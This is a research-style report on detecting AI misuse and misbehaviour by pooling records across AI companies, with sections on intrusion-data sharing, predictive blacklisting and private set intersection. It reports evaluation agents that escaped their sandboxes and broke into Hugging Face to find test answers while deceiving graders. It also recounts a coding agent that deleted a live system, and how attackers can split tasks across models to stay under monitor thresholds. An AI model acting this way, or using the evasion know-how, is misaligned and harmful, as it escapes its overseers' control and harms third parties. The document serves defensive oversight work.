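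VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes hackers who used Claude for most of the work and Codex to help with research, review reports and examine machines. Anthropic's records would therefore have contained far more evidence than OpenAI's, and a warning from Anthropic would have helped OpenAI more than one from OpenAI would have helped Anthropic.

### One operation at two companies

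The clearest public case of a job divided between two developers' models is an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands on the agencies' computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. Barrientos's *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* says the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, and that the model produced 2,597 intelligence reports. The attacker seems to have used different models for different stages of the crime, and there is no sign that they did so to hide it.

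Claude's part in the attack was suspicious even without OpenAI's records. The attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward, but Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Using OpenAI's model to analyse the data may have looked more ordinary, since many honest users ask a model to summarise large files. If Anthropic had told OpenAI which agencies were under attack and when, OpenAI could have searched its own records for those agencies' data.

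An outside firm, Gambit Security, found the Claude conversations in publicly available material. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated the firm's claims and banned the accounts.

Influence operations have also used several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly found groups that seemed to do this. One was a Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News. Its operators produced a video script with ChatGPT, cut it into two-sentence pieces and asked it to write a video-generation prompt for each piece. They apparently meant to paste these prompts into another company's model, although OpenAI could not confirm which one. If that company kept its users' prompts, the two companies could look for prompts that exactly match ChatGPT's output.

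In the same report, OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025 to a group that OpenAI had banned in 2024 under the name A2Z. OpenAI credited the detail in Anthropic's public report for helping it make the link. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) presents the link as a sign that the group was using both companies' tools. The group might instead have moved to Claude after losing its ChatGPT accounts. Both companies had acted against the group before OpenAI published the link, so the discovery probably did more to explain the operation than to stop it.

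In each of these cases, someone had a suspicious record to start from, so the cases support sharing indicators more strongly than they support pooling unflagged records. But the sample is biased, because investigators are much less likely to find an operation in which every part looks harmless.

### Work done on downloaded models

Part of an attack can also run on a downloaded model and leave no record with any AI company. Anthropic rates the risk from an attacker by combining activity across its own chat service, coding tool and programming interface. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

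An attacker who runs some parts of a task on a downloaded model can choose which parts to hide. Suppose five companies pool their records and run a monitor that adds up the suspicion scores of similar requests. In the earlier example, five parts that each scored 0.5 totalled 2.5, which exceeded the review threshold of 2. If the attacker ran two of them on a downloaded model, the total would fall to 1.5, and the companies would miss the attack. In the programming experiment by Jones and colleagues, the only openly harmful step ran on the weak model, so even a complete pool of the developers' records might contain nothing suspicious.

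The strength of this objection depends on what downloadable models can do. An attacker who needs help from hosted models still leaves records with their developers, even if those records look harmless. That help can be more useful when the downloadable model is more capable. Claude 3 Opus paired with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 succeeded in writing flawed programs 4% of the time, compared with 43% when paired with the 70-billion-parameter version. But once a downloadable model can do the whole task, the attacker no longer needs a hosted one, and pooling AI developers' records would not help detect the attack.

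Some groups with access to downloadable models have still exposed themselves by using hosted ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports claimed that the wider programme had 300 operators in one province and had tried locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

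OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the status report and found matching posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Although the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, OpenAI could see the plan behind the accounts and the platforms could see the accounts themselves, so each had evidence that could help the other.

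Attackers may become more careful once they learn that such reports give them away, but four months later OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to write propaganda and edit work reports. OpenAI could not determine why the groups had not used Chinese models.

Using a downloaded model also doesn't hide what an attacker does to other people's systems. The French-speaking attacker in the Talos study had a list of 9,180 machines to target and collected data from 54 of them. The owners of those 54 machines could have recorded the intrusions whichever model had written the tools. In one of OpenAI's 2025 cases, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. An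 AI company and an email provider could find that link by comparing addresses, even if the attacker had written every message on a private computer.

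## Misbehaviour by AI systems that leaves traces in several organisations

An AI system can do harm that neither its developer nor its user asked for. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

When an AI system misbehaves, the evidence can end up in several organisations even though no attacker has divided up the work. The developer holds the model's outputs and written reasoning, the user sees what the agent reported, and the owner of any system the agent touched has logs of what it did there. In the extreme case, which researchers call loss of control, an AI system operates entirely outside human control.

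### Transcripts that users post in public

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, gathers evidence from users rather than from companies. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches publicly posted conversations for signs of scheming, deception and other worrying behaviour by AI systems. CLTR calls the Observatory a prototype.

According to Bollinger and colleagues, the Observatory has documented hundreds of real-world incidents, which they treat as possible precursors of loss of control. They write that nobody has yet confirmed a case of actual loss of control. Their expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, works at CLTR, so their good opinion of the Observatory is not fully independent.

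Users of many different products post transcripts in the same public places, so a collector can compare the products without any developer's permission, and no company has to show its records to a competitor. The users themselves chose to publish. Public transcripts are therefore an easy way to pool sightings of behaviour too rare for one developer to notice. But users post them only when they think something was wrong, so the collection, like indicator sharing, misses anything that looked normal to everyone who saw it.

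The number of posts is also a poor guide to how often AI systems misbehave. It is roughly

posts = N × p × s,

where N is the number of sessions, p is the share of sessions with misbehaviour, and s is the share of those that a user notices and posts. Suppose there are 100 million sessions in six months, one in 100,000 goes wrong, and users post 5% of the bad ones. A collector would find 50 posts. If the number of sessions and the share posted both double in the next six months, the collector will find 200. The count has risen fourfold, although the systems behave exactly as well as before.

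Comparing products has the same problem, because s differs between them. Programmers who use a coding agent at home can post whatever they like, while a bank's staff would probably break their contracts by doing so. People also prefer to post what is funny or alarming, so they are more likely to post about a model that deletes a database and apologises at length than about one that quietly skips a safety check. Users also can't post about a deception they haven't noticed.

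Some posts are staged. A user can tell a model to play a villain and then crop the instruction out of the screenshot, or edit the text. Someone collecting these posts can ask for the whole conversation or try to reproduce it, but models give different answers to the same prompt, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the post was staged. The developer could often tell from its own records whether a post is real, if it still has them and can find the right account.

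The developer could also supply the missing denominator. If a collector sent it a description of behaviour seen in public posts, the developer could search its own records and report how many sessions it searched and how many matched, without disclosing any conversations. However, the collector would have to trust the developer's count of faults in its own product.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

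In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, and had no direct access to the internet. But they could download software packages through Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran on its own network.

The agents began to leave one another messages in Artifactory and later used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test, ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026), of the research group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

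Greenblatt investigated the agents' behaviour with two staff of the evaluation group METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, so OpenAI did not have to send its records out.

The two companies' accounts give the following order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What drew attention | What staff found and did |
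|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI | A team's own observation | Saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI | Security tool reported scanning of the internal network | Traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Alert after Artifactory stopped working | Found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, took it offline and rebuilt it |
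| About 13 July | Hugging Face | Several signals in its security data | Detected the break-in and shut the agents out |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Security tool reported unusual requests by Artifactory's accounts | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Both | Stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | Compared details and found that they were probably investigating the same incident |

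Hugging Face's own records were enough to detect and stop the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses an AI model to sort through its security data, and that a combination of several signals revealed the attack. The company does not give the time of its first alert. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to Saturday 11 July and reports that Hugging Face shut the agents out two days later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

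Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Much of this log seems to have come from outside Hugging Face's servers. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later account that investigators reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The earliest were from 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers. As in the Talos study, the attackers left a detailed record of their work where others could read it.

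Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, which also kept the stolen credentials on the company's own machines. The company learned what the attackers had done, but when it published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model they had used.

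### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI also had enough evidence to act on its own before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June its responders knew that agents in the hacking test were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage of 5 July, OpenAI removed the agents' shared password and blocked the flaws they had used, but restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

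OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Some staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. Staff held different pieces of the evidence and nobody put them together, which is a smaller version of the problem that separate companies have.

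OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of what models write while they reason. It calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the test's automatic graders. But the company made the calculation after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false positive rate. Another alert also would not have helped if staff had again let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

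### How the two companies found the connection

Neither company worked out the whole story from its own records alone. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised at the time that the attack on Hugging Face had come from OpenAI.

The alert of 19 July came from later activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and it did not concern Hugging Face either. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff searched files that agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and found Hugging Face credentials there. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to help cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

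OpenAI says that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. These details connected the two investigations within a day.

The companies therefore did not need to combine evidence to detect or stop the break-in, but they learned who was responsible by exchanging just a few indicators. Credentials are especially useful for linking investigations because they are usually long random strings, so two unrelated investigations would almost never find the same one.

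The server name pointed to OpenAI, so Hugging Face might have made the connection without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's report does not give the date on which Hugging Face found the name or recognised whose server it was.

An earlier exchange of information could have prevented some harm. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model came across key material that the earlier attack had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. If Hugging Face had passed the server name to OpenAI on 17 July, OpenAI might have shut down the tests and cleared Artifactory two days sooner. Hugging Face had extracted indicators by the time of its disclosure but did not include them. A victim can have good reason not to publish indicators, because the list also shows the attacker what the defenders have found, but that reason does not apply to a private message to a company whose server appears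 in the logs.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents. That is about right counting from the end of the attack on 13 July, but it took nine days counting from the break-in on 11 July. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later report shows that the alert concerned other activity, and that OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face from the recovered credentials and Hugging Face's reply.

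Several other organisations held pieces of the evidence. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used Organization 1's storage with a customer's real credentials, which someone had exposed on the internet. Much of this activity may have looked to Organization 1 like the customer's own work. The agents also ran commands in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and passed data through public websites that store text or take screenshots. In late July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services that its agents had used in the Hugging Face attack, and said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

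This case was easier to reconstruct than many future ones might be. The agents ran on their developer's own machines. The developer had logs of their reasoning and found little sign that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. An agent running on a downloaded model might leave no such records with any developer.

### Who holds the most telling records

Bollinger and colleagues published *Signals in the Noise* on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before the break-in. They asked whether outsiders could detect loss of control from open sources, meaning information that anyone can lawfully obtain. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners from fields including computer security, running advanced AI models, tracking weapons programmes and investigating human rights abuses.

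The study covers two kinds of danger. In the first, an agent escapes from where it was running and gathers resources for itself. In the second, an agent that an organisation has legitimately deployed goes beyond what its operators intended, as happened at Amazon Web Services. Bollinger and colleagues recommend prioritising the second because it needs no new capabilities, whereas systems had not fully shown the capabilities needed for the first. That recommendation soon became outdated, because OpenAI's agents escaped, collected credentials and used other people's computers, although they were seeking test answers rather than power.

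Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that misbehaving AI systems might leave, and rate each on how feasible it is to watch for and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for others | Medium | High |
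| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code collections, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
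| Security practices of AI suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Typical habits in how agents set up their infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions, such as acting independently | Medium | Medium |
| Constant activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Bollinger and colleagues give outsiders little chance of seeing unexpected connections, but judge that somebody with a legal right to the relevant logs could easily watch for them. They write that many of the most revealing traces, such as a model's activity data and the internal logs of requests to it, belong to companies that keep them private. Cloud companies and model providers can see such traces, but mostly they are not the ones looking for dangerous behaviour by AI systems. No single institution has all the network data, financial data and knowledge of AI that the task requires.

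The interviewees had most confidence in network traffic to model providers. An agent that depends on a large hosted model has to contact it for every step of its reasoning, and only a few cloud companies run such models. Such traffic would probably not have helped in July, because OpenAI's agents were using OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own systems. Elsewhere, a misbehaving agent may contact the same providers as vast numbers of legitimate agents, so a monitor would need some other sign to tell them apart.

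Other traces fit the incident better. The attacker used great skill for a trivial aim, breaking into a company to cheat on a test, and the number of automated actions helped Hugging Face recognise that it was an AI system. The public sources also contained a useful warning. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Anyone who scanned the site for leaked keys could have found them first, without access to private records.

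Still, the developer had information that outsiders lacked. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A monitor at OpenAI could have watched the agents assigned unsolved tasks most closely. Hugging Face saw only what the agents did on its servers, so it could not have known which of them were stuck on such tasks.

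The same finding shows why excessive effort is hard to use as a sign of misbehaviour. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, which is valuable in an agent with a hard but legitimate task. A monitor that flagged every agent for doing more than it was asked could produce many false alarms. The table grades traces as high, medium or low but does not give recall or false positive rates. Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory and say they have not tested them against real incidents.

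Such signs would also be harder to share between organisations than a stolen credential. Two companies can check whether they hold the same credential, but they learn little from a report that an agent used "more effort than the task needs" unless they measure effort in the same way and know what the task was. They would need a common format for describing an agent's behaviour and an agreed list of what counts as suspicious.

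### The proposal for a federated monitoring body

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body independent of the leading AI developers and of any one country. It would be a federation of separate organisations. It would start with open sources and get private data through agreements with infrastructure companies and through governments' AI safety institutes. Bollinger and colleagues think charitable funding could pay for a start now, before governments settle their own plans, and they consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most important single step.

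They are sceptical of governance that depends on goodwill, and list reliance on voluntary compliance as one weakness of ethics guidelines. The events of July give some support both to this view and to the opposite one. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face had a reason to compare what they knew, they did so in a day, although no law or central body required it. But their conversation began with a request about cancelled credentials, and either company could easily have started it three days earlier.

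A monitoring body that used only open sources would have learned that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face on 16 July, when everyone else did. It would have needed the server name from Hugging Face to link the attack to OpenAI. It could have given a warning before the break-in only if OpenAI had reported the events of 27 June or 5 July. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about the software flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. It is doubtful that OpenAI would also have told a monitoring body about the agents, because the leaders who would have had to judge the matter serious did not yet understand the message board's importance.

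## Intrusion records pooled by many computer networks

Network operators have pooled records of attacks since the early 2000s, which has let researchers measure what a network gains by joining a pool. These records are unusually easy to combine because each one normally includes the IP address (a number that identifies a machine on the internet) that the suspicious traffic came from. An analyst can link two networks' records by looking for the same address in both.

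### Attackers that strike several networks

In *Collaborating Against Common Enemies* (2005), Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi compared alerts from about 1,700 intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network's traffic for signs of attack. Forty of the systems protected customers of one large internet provider, three belonged to universities, and the rest sent their logs to a shared collection called DShield. The logs covered one to three months between July 2004 and January 2005.

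On an average day, a network received suspicious traffic from about 7,500 addresses. About 1,500 of them, or 20%, also attacked at least one other network in the study, and these shared attackers caused 40% of all alerts. A shared attacker appeared at ten networks on average. More than 75% of the time, it reached the next network within ten minutes, so a list of attackers sent out once a day would usually arrive too late.

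Most networks shared attackers with only four to six others, and these groups barely changed over a month. Networks were more likely to be in the same group if they received similar types of attack, but not if they had neighbouring addresses. This suggests that networks in a group ran similar software and that attackers were working through lists of targets with a particular weakness. The evidence is indirect, because Katti and colleagues mostly did not know what software the networks ran.

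They then simulated a simple form of cooperation. A network blocks an address after 1,000 suspicious packets, or small units of data, in a day. Once it has seen 50 packets from an address, it asks its partners for their counts and blocks the address if the total passes 1,000. An attacker who sent 300 packets to each of four partners would stay below the limit at each one, but the address would be blocked because the total is 1,200.

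| Partners | Shared attackers missed | Reduction in alerts to read |
|---|---|---|
| All networks | 0% | 80.6% |
| The network's own group | 5.0% | 73.4% |
| The same number of networks, chosen at random | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| None | 38.7% | 35.5% |

The table counts an attacker as missed if cooperation among all the networks would have led to a block. Working with random partners was hardly better than working alone, but working with its own group gave a network nearly all the benefit of the full pool. Sharing within the group also needed only 1.3 queries a minute per network, compared with 455 for the full pool. A network with so few partners can check their reputations and sign contracts with them.

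Katti and colleagues chose the limit of 1,000 packets because it kept false positives below 1% in the logs they could check. They applied the same limit to the combined counts from several networks, but did not report how many innocent addresses this would have blocked. They warn that their results describe the internet of 2004 and 2005 and may not hold for later years.

### DShield and predictive blacklists

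DShield is run by volunteers at the Internet Storm Center, a free warning service supported by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to the centre's *ISC History and Overview*, participants remove identifying information from their firewall logs before submitting them, and can submit them anonymously. Those who register receive reports that include how many other sites their attackers have targeted. In *How to contribute your data to DShield / ISC*, the centre asks for many different kinds of submitter rather than a few large ones, and says home users' data is often the most interesting.

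This arrangement falls between indicator sharing and record pooling. Contributors send logs of unwanted traffic without deciding which entries are real attacks, but they don't share records of their normal traffic. Privacy is a smaller problem than in most pools because an entry mainly describes the attacker. DShield also removes part of the attacked machine's address.

The simplest way to use such a pool is to publish a blacklist of the most active attackers' addresses, which networks can block or watch. But many of these attackers will never target a given network. A network can instead list the addresses that have attacked it most, but that list leaves out new attackers. Zhang, Porras and Ullrich, in *Highly Predictive Blacklisting*, used the pool to make a separate list for each network, based on who had attacked similar networks.

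Their method first measures how closely two networks are related. If network i has seen m_i attackers, network j has seen m_j, and m_ij of these are the same, the strength of the link is

W_ij = (m_ij / m_i) × (m_ij / m_j).

Suppose network A has recorded three attackers and network B four, with two in common. The strength of their link is 2/3 × 2/4, or about 0.33. Network C has also recorded four attackers but shares only one with A, so its link to A has a strength of about 0.08. An address that has attacked B but not yet A scores 0.33 for A, and one that has attacked both B and C but not yet A scores about 0.42. An address that has attacked two networks with no link to A scores zero, although a list of the most active attackers would rank it above the one that attacked only B.

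The method then passes part of each score on to related networks, much as Google's PageRank does with links between web pages. An address can therefore get a score for A by attacking a network related to B. Finally, the system moves addresses up the list if their activity resembles that of spreading malicious software.

Zhang and colleagues tested lists of 1,000 entries on DShield logs from late 2007, when the pool had about 1,700 contributors and received 30 million log entries a day. They built each list from five days of logs and counted a hit whenever a listed address appeared in the network's log over the next five days. The new lists averaged about 123,000 hits, against about 91,000 for either simpler kind. The test covered only about 700 networks, or 41% of contributors, because the others had sent too few reports or had no meaningful link to any other contributor.

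The 123,000 hits across 700 networks average about 176 for each list of 1,000, so more than four-fifths of the entries never appeared at the network during the test. Soldo, Le and Markopoulou (2009), in *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System*, later raised the number of hits by another 57% on average with methods similar to those used to recommend films. Both teams judged their lists by hits and did not measure how many wrong predictions the lists contained.

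### How two firms can compare lists in private

Many organisations refuse to send logs to a central pool. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015), in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, note that the data can expose private information, help competitors or reveal negligence. Organisations also worry about liability, which a later US law on sharing threat information tried to reduce. Freudiger and colleagues proposed that two organisations first count the attackers they have in common, then share only their records of those attackers. Both steps can use private set intersection, which finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

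A simpler idea is to exchange hashes of the entries. A hash function turns any entry into a scrambled number that nobody can directly reverse, and always turns the same entry into the same number. Lecture notes from Aarhus University describe this method as common in practice but insecure. *Private Set Intersection* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) explains that someone can hash every possible entry and see which results are on the other party's list. There are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses in the older, shorter format, so a computer that calculates 100 million hashes a second could hash them all in less than a minute.

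One of the earliest forms of private set intersection prevents this by having each side use a secret number. Suppose firms A and B each have two suspicious addresses. They agree on a hash function and a prime number, here 47, and each picks a secret power, 3 for A and 5 for B. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

1. Each firm hashes its addresses. Suppose A gets 9 and 12, and B gets 12 and 6.
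2. A raises its numbers to the power 3, divides by 47 and keeps the remainders, 24 and 36. It sends these to B.
3. B raises them to the power 5, again keeping the remainders after division by 47, and returns 25 and 18 in the same order.
4. B raises its own numbers to the power 5 in the same way and sends A the results, 14 and 21, in random order.
5. A raises these to the power 3 and gets 18 and 2.
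6. A sees 18 in both lists. It was second in the list that B returned, so A knows that its second address is also on B's list.

The method works because raising a number to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power 5 and then 3. B can still hash every possible address, but it cannot tell which results match A's numbers because it does not know A's secret power. With numbers as large as those used in practice, nobody knows a feasible way to work out that power.

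The exchange still reveals some information. Each firm learns the length of the other's list, and A learns that B has also seen the shared address, from which A may infer that B was under attack. A could also cheat by adding addresses it has never seen to its own list to find out whether they are on B's. Freudiger and colleagues assume that the parties enter their true lists. They also use a stricter version that reveals only the number of shared entries, which is enough for choosing partners.

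Private set intersection also needs an exact match. If the attacker used address 203.0.113.7 against A and 203.0.113.8 against B, the hashes would be unrelated and the firms would find no match. They could drop the last part of each address before hashing, but that would treat 256 addresses as one. Katti and colleagues decided against matching address ranges because blocking a whole range could shut out innocent users.

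### More hits and more errors

Freudiger and colleagues tested their idea on two months of DShield data, about two billion entries. They repeatedly picked 100 networks at random, paired those with the most attackers in common, and used five days of logs to predict each network's attackers on the next day.

A network can benefit from a partner's records of attackers it already knows, because the partner may have seen them more recently. The prediction formula gives the most recent day a weight of 0.9, the day before 0.09 and the day before that 0.009. If the partner saw an address on the most recent day and the network last saw it two days earlier, the partner's record counts a hundred times as much as the network's own.

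The networks that shared data made 105% more correct predictions on average. Sharing only the records of common attackers worked almost as well as sharing everything, and it raised the number of wrong predictions by 4% instead of 55%. However, the 105% gain applies only to the roughly 19 in 100 networks that ended up with a partner.

*On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro, 2018) re-examined these methods using data from 70 DShield networks over 15 days in May 2015. De Cristofaro also worked on the earlier study. The new study gave every method the same task and counted errors as well as hits. It also tested a hybrid method, in which a coordinator groups similar networks using the number of attackers each pair has in common, without seeing their logs. Members of each group then share their records of the attackers they have in common.

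The table below compares the methods with a network that predicts alone. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predictions that are correct.

| Method | Change in hits | Change in false positives | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network alone | – | – | 0.26–0.28 |
| Central pool (Soldo and colleagues) | up to +99% | 5- to 50-fold increase | 0.14 |
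| Pairs that share common attackers (Freudiger and colleagues) | +13% | +13% | 0.28–0.29 |
| Hybrid groups | +27% | +33% | 0.30 |

The central pool nearly doubled the hits but produced so many wrong predictions that its F1 was about half that of a network working alone. The hybrid did best, but its precision was only 0.19, compared with 0.18 for a network alone. Its groups had six members on average, close to the size that Katti and colleagues had found more than ten years earlier. The coordinator left out networks without a close match, and only about a third took part. In a version that included every network, F1 was 0.27, no better than for a network working alone.

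The gain from sharing in pairs was 105% in the earlier study but only 13% in the study by Melis and colleagues. Melis and colleagues left out the ten largest contributors, which may have removed some of the most useful partners. They may also have averaged the gain over all the networks, not just those that shared. The earlier study's gain would be about 20% if averaged over all 100 of its networks.

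A false positive in these studies is a listed address that did not appear in the network's log the next day. It might belong to an innocent user, or to a real attacker who was targeting other networks that day. The 50-fold increase therefore means that the pool became much worse at predicting who would attack a particular network, not that it listed 50 times as many innocent people. The harm depends on what the network does with its list, and Melis and colleagues point out that a network can slow down or inspect traffic from a listed address instead of blocking it.

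### What a single threat feed misses

Companies can also buy indicators from security vendors, which gather them through their own research and from their customers' networks. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences forbid customers to pass on the data. One of the researchers got access by interning at a customer of both vendors.

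Both vendors said they tracked the same 22 groups of attackers. From 2013 to 2018, only 2.8% of the IP addresses they linked to these groups appeared in both feeds. The overlap was 4.0% for website names and 2.5% for file fingerprints. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first. The shared attackers that Katti and colleagues studied usually reached their next target within ten minutes.

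The overlap between two vendors' lists also gives a rough estimate of how much each vendor sees. If a vendor found indicators at random, it would have about the same share of its rival's list as of all indicators. In a comparison covering five months of 2018, the first vendor had 1.3% of the second's indicators, and the second had 13% of the first's. Under that assumption, the first vendor saw about 1% of all indicators and the second about 13%. The true figures could be higher if the vendors watched different regions or customers, and nobody has a complete list to check them against. Still, a customer with one feed should not assume that an address is safe because it is missing from that feed.

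Bouwman and colleagues checked four free feeds and found less than 1% of either vendor's indicators in any of them. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), a study of a wider range of public and commercial feeds, also reports significant limits in their coverage and accuracy.

When feeds overlap so little, combining them gives much wider coverage, but private set intersection helps little. In the five-month comparison, it would have returned only the 44 indicators that both vendors already had. To benefit from each other's discoveries, the vendors would have to reveal the indicators that only one of them had, which are the ones their customers pay for.

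Volunteers have less reason to withhold data. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large volunteer community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing services covered 58.4% of the website names on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The volunteers therefore added proportionally more information about the new threat.

### What carries over to AI conversations

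The text of an AI conversation contains no equivalent of an attacking address. Two companies' models may receive parts of the same attack in different words, so private set intersection would find no match. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built can group requests by similar meaning, but it needs to read them.

For AI companies, the nearest equivalents are account details, such as payment cards, and the network addresses that customers connect from. The calculation would not be an obstacle, since in tests by Melis and colleagues, two organisations with 4,000 entries each could find their common entries and exchange the related records in just over a second. AI companies could start by counting how many payment cards appear on more than one company's list of banned accounts, then use the count to decide whether sharing anything else is worthwhile. A low count would be hard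 to interpret, though, because a careful attacker would not reuse a card.

A DShield entry describes an outsider who sent unwanted traffic, but an AI company's account records describe its own customers. If two companies compared all their accounts, at least one of them would learn which customers they had in common, even if the method were perfectly private. Comparing only banned accounts would avoid most of this, but then a company could find a match only after both had caught the attacker. One company could instead check its banned accounts against all of the other's customers. This would find attackers the other company had missed, but it would also reveal some of that company's customers.

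The choice of partners probably matters for AI companies too. Networks gained most from others that faced the same kinds of attack, so two developers of coding agents may have more useful information for each other than for a company that develops image generators. AI companies may also have more time to act than network operators did. The attack on Mexican government agencies lasted from December 2025 to February 2026, so even a weekly exchange could have been useful.

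The network studies are only a loose guide to how many attackers AI companies have in common. In the study by Katti and colleagues, about 80% of the addresses that attacked a network appeared at no other network, but the study's 1,700 systems covered only a small part of the internet. A few companies run most of the leading AI models, so an attacker who uses several models is more likely than one who attacks several networks to leave records with two members of a pool.

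## The US system for sharing cyber threat information

In the network studies, organisations gained most from partners that faced the same kinds of attack. The United States has grouped firms in a similar way since 1998, when a presidential directive encouraged each industry that runs essential services, such as banking or electricity, to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Firms use their industry's ISAC to exchange threat information. In 2016 the federal government added its own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is open to every industry. ISACs and AIS both depend mainly on indicator sharing.

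The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, is a non-profit founded in 1999 and funded by its members. A bank that finds a malicious email can report it, anonymously if it prefers, and the centre passes the warning to the other members. In September 2012, while attackers were flooding large US banks' websites with traffic, FS-ISAC raised its threat level for the whole industry.

Firms in other fields can start similar groups fairly easily. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) cover any formal or informal collaboration that gathers, analyses and passes on security information about critical infrastructure, and do not mention a licence.

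### How an indicator passes through the federal exchange

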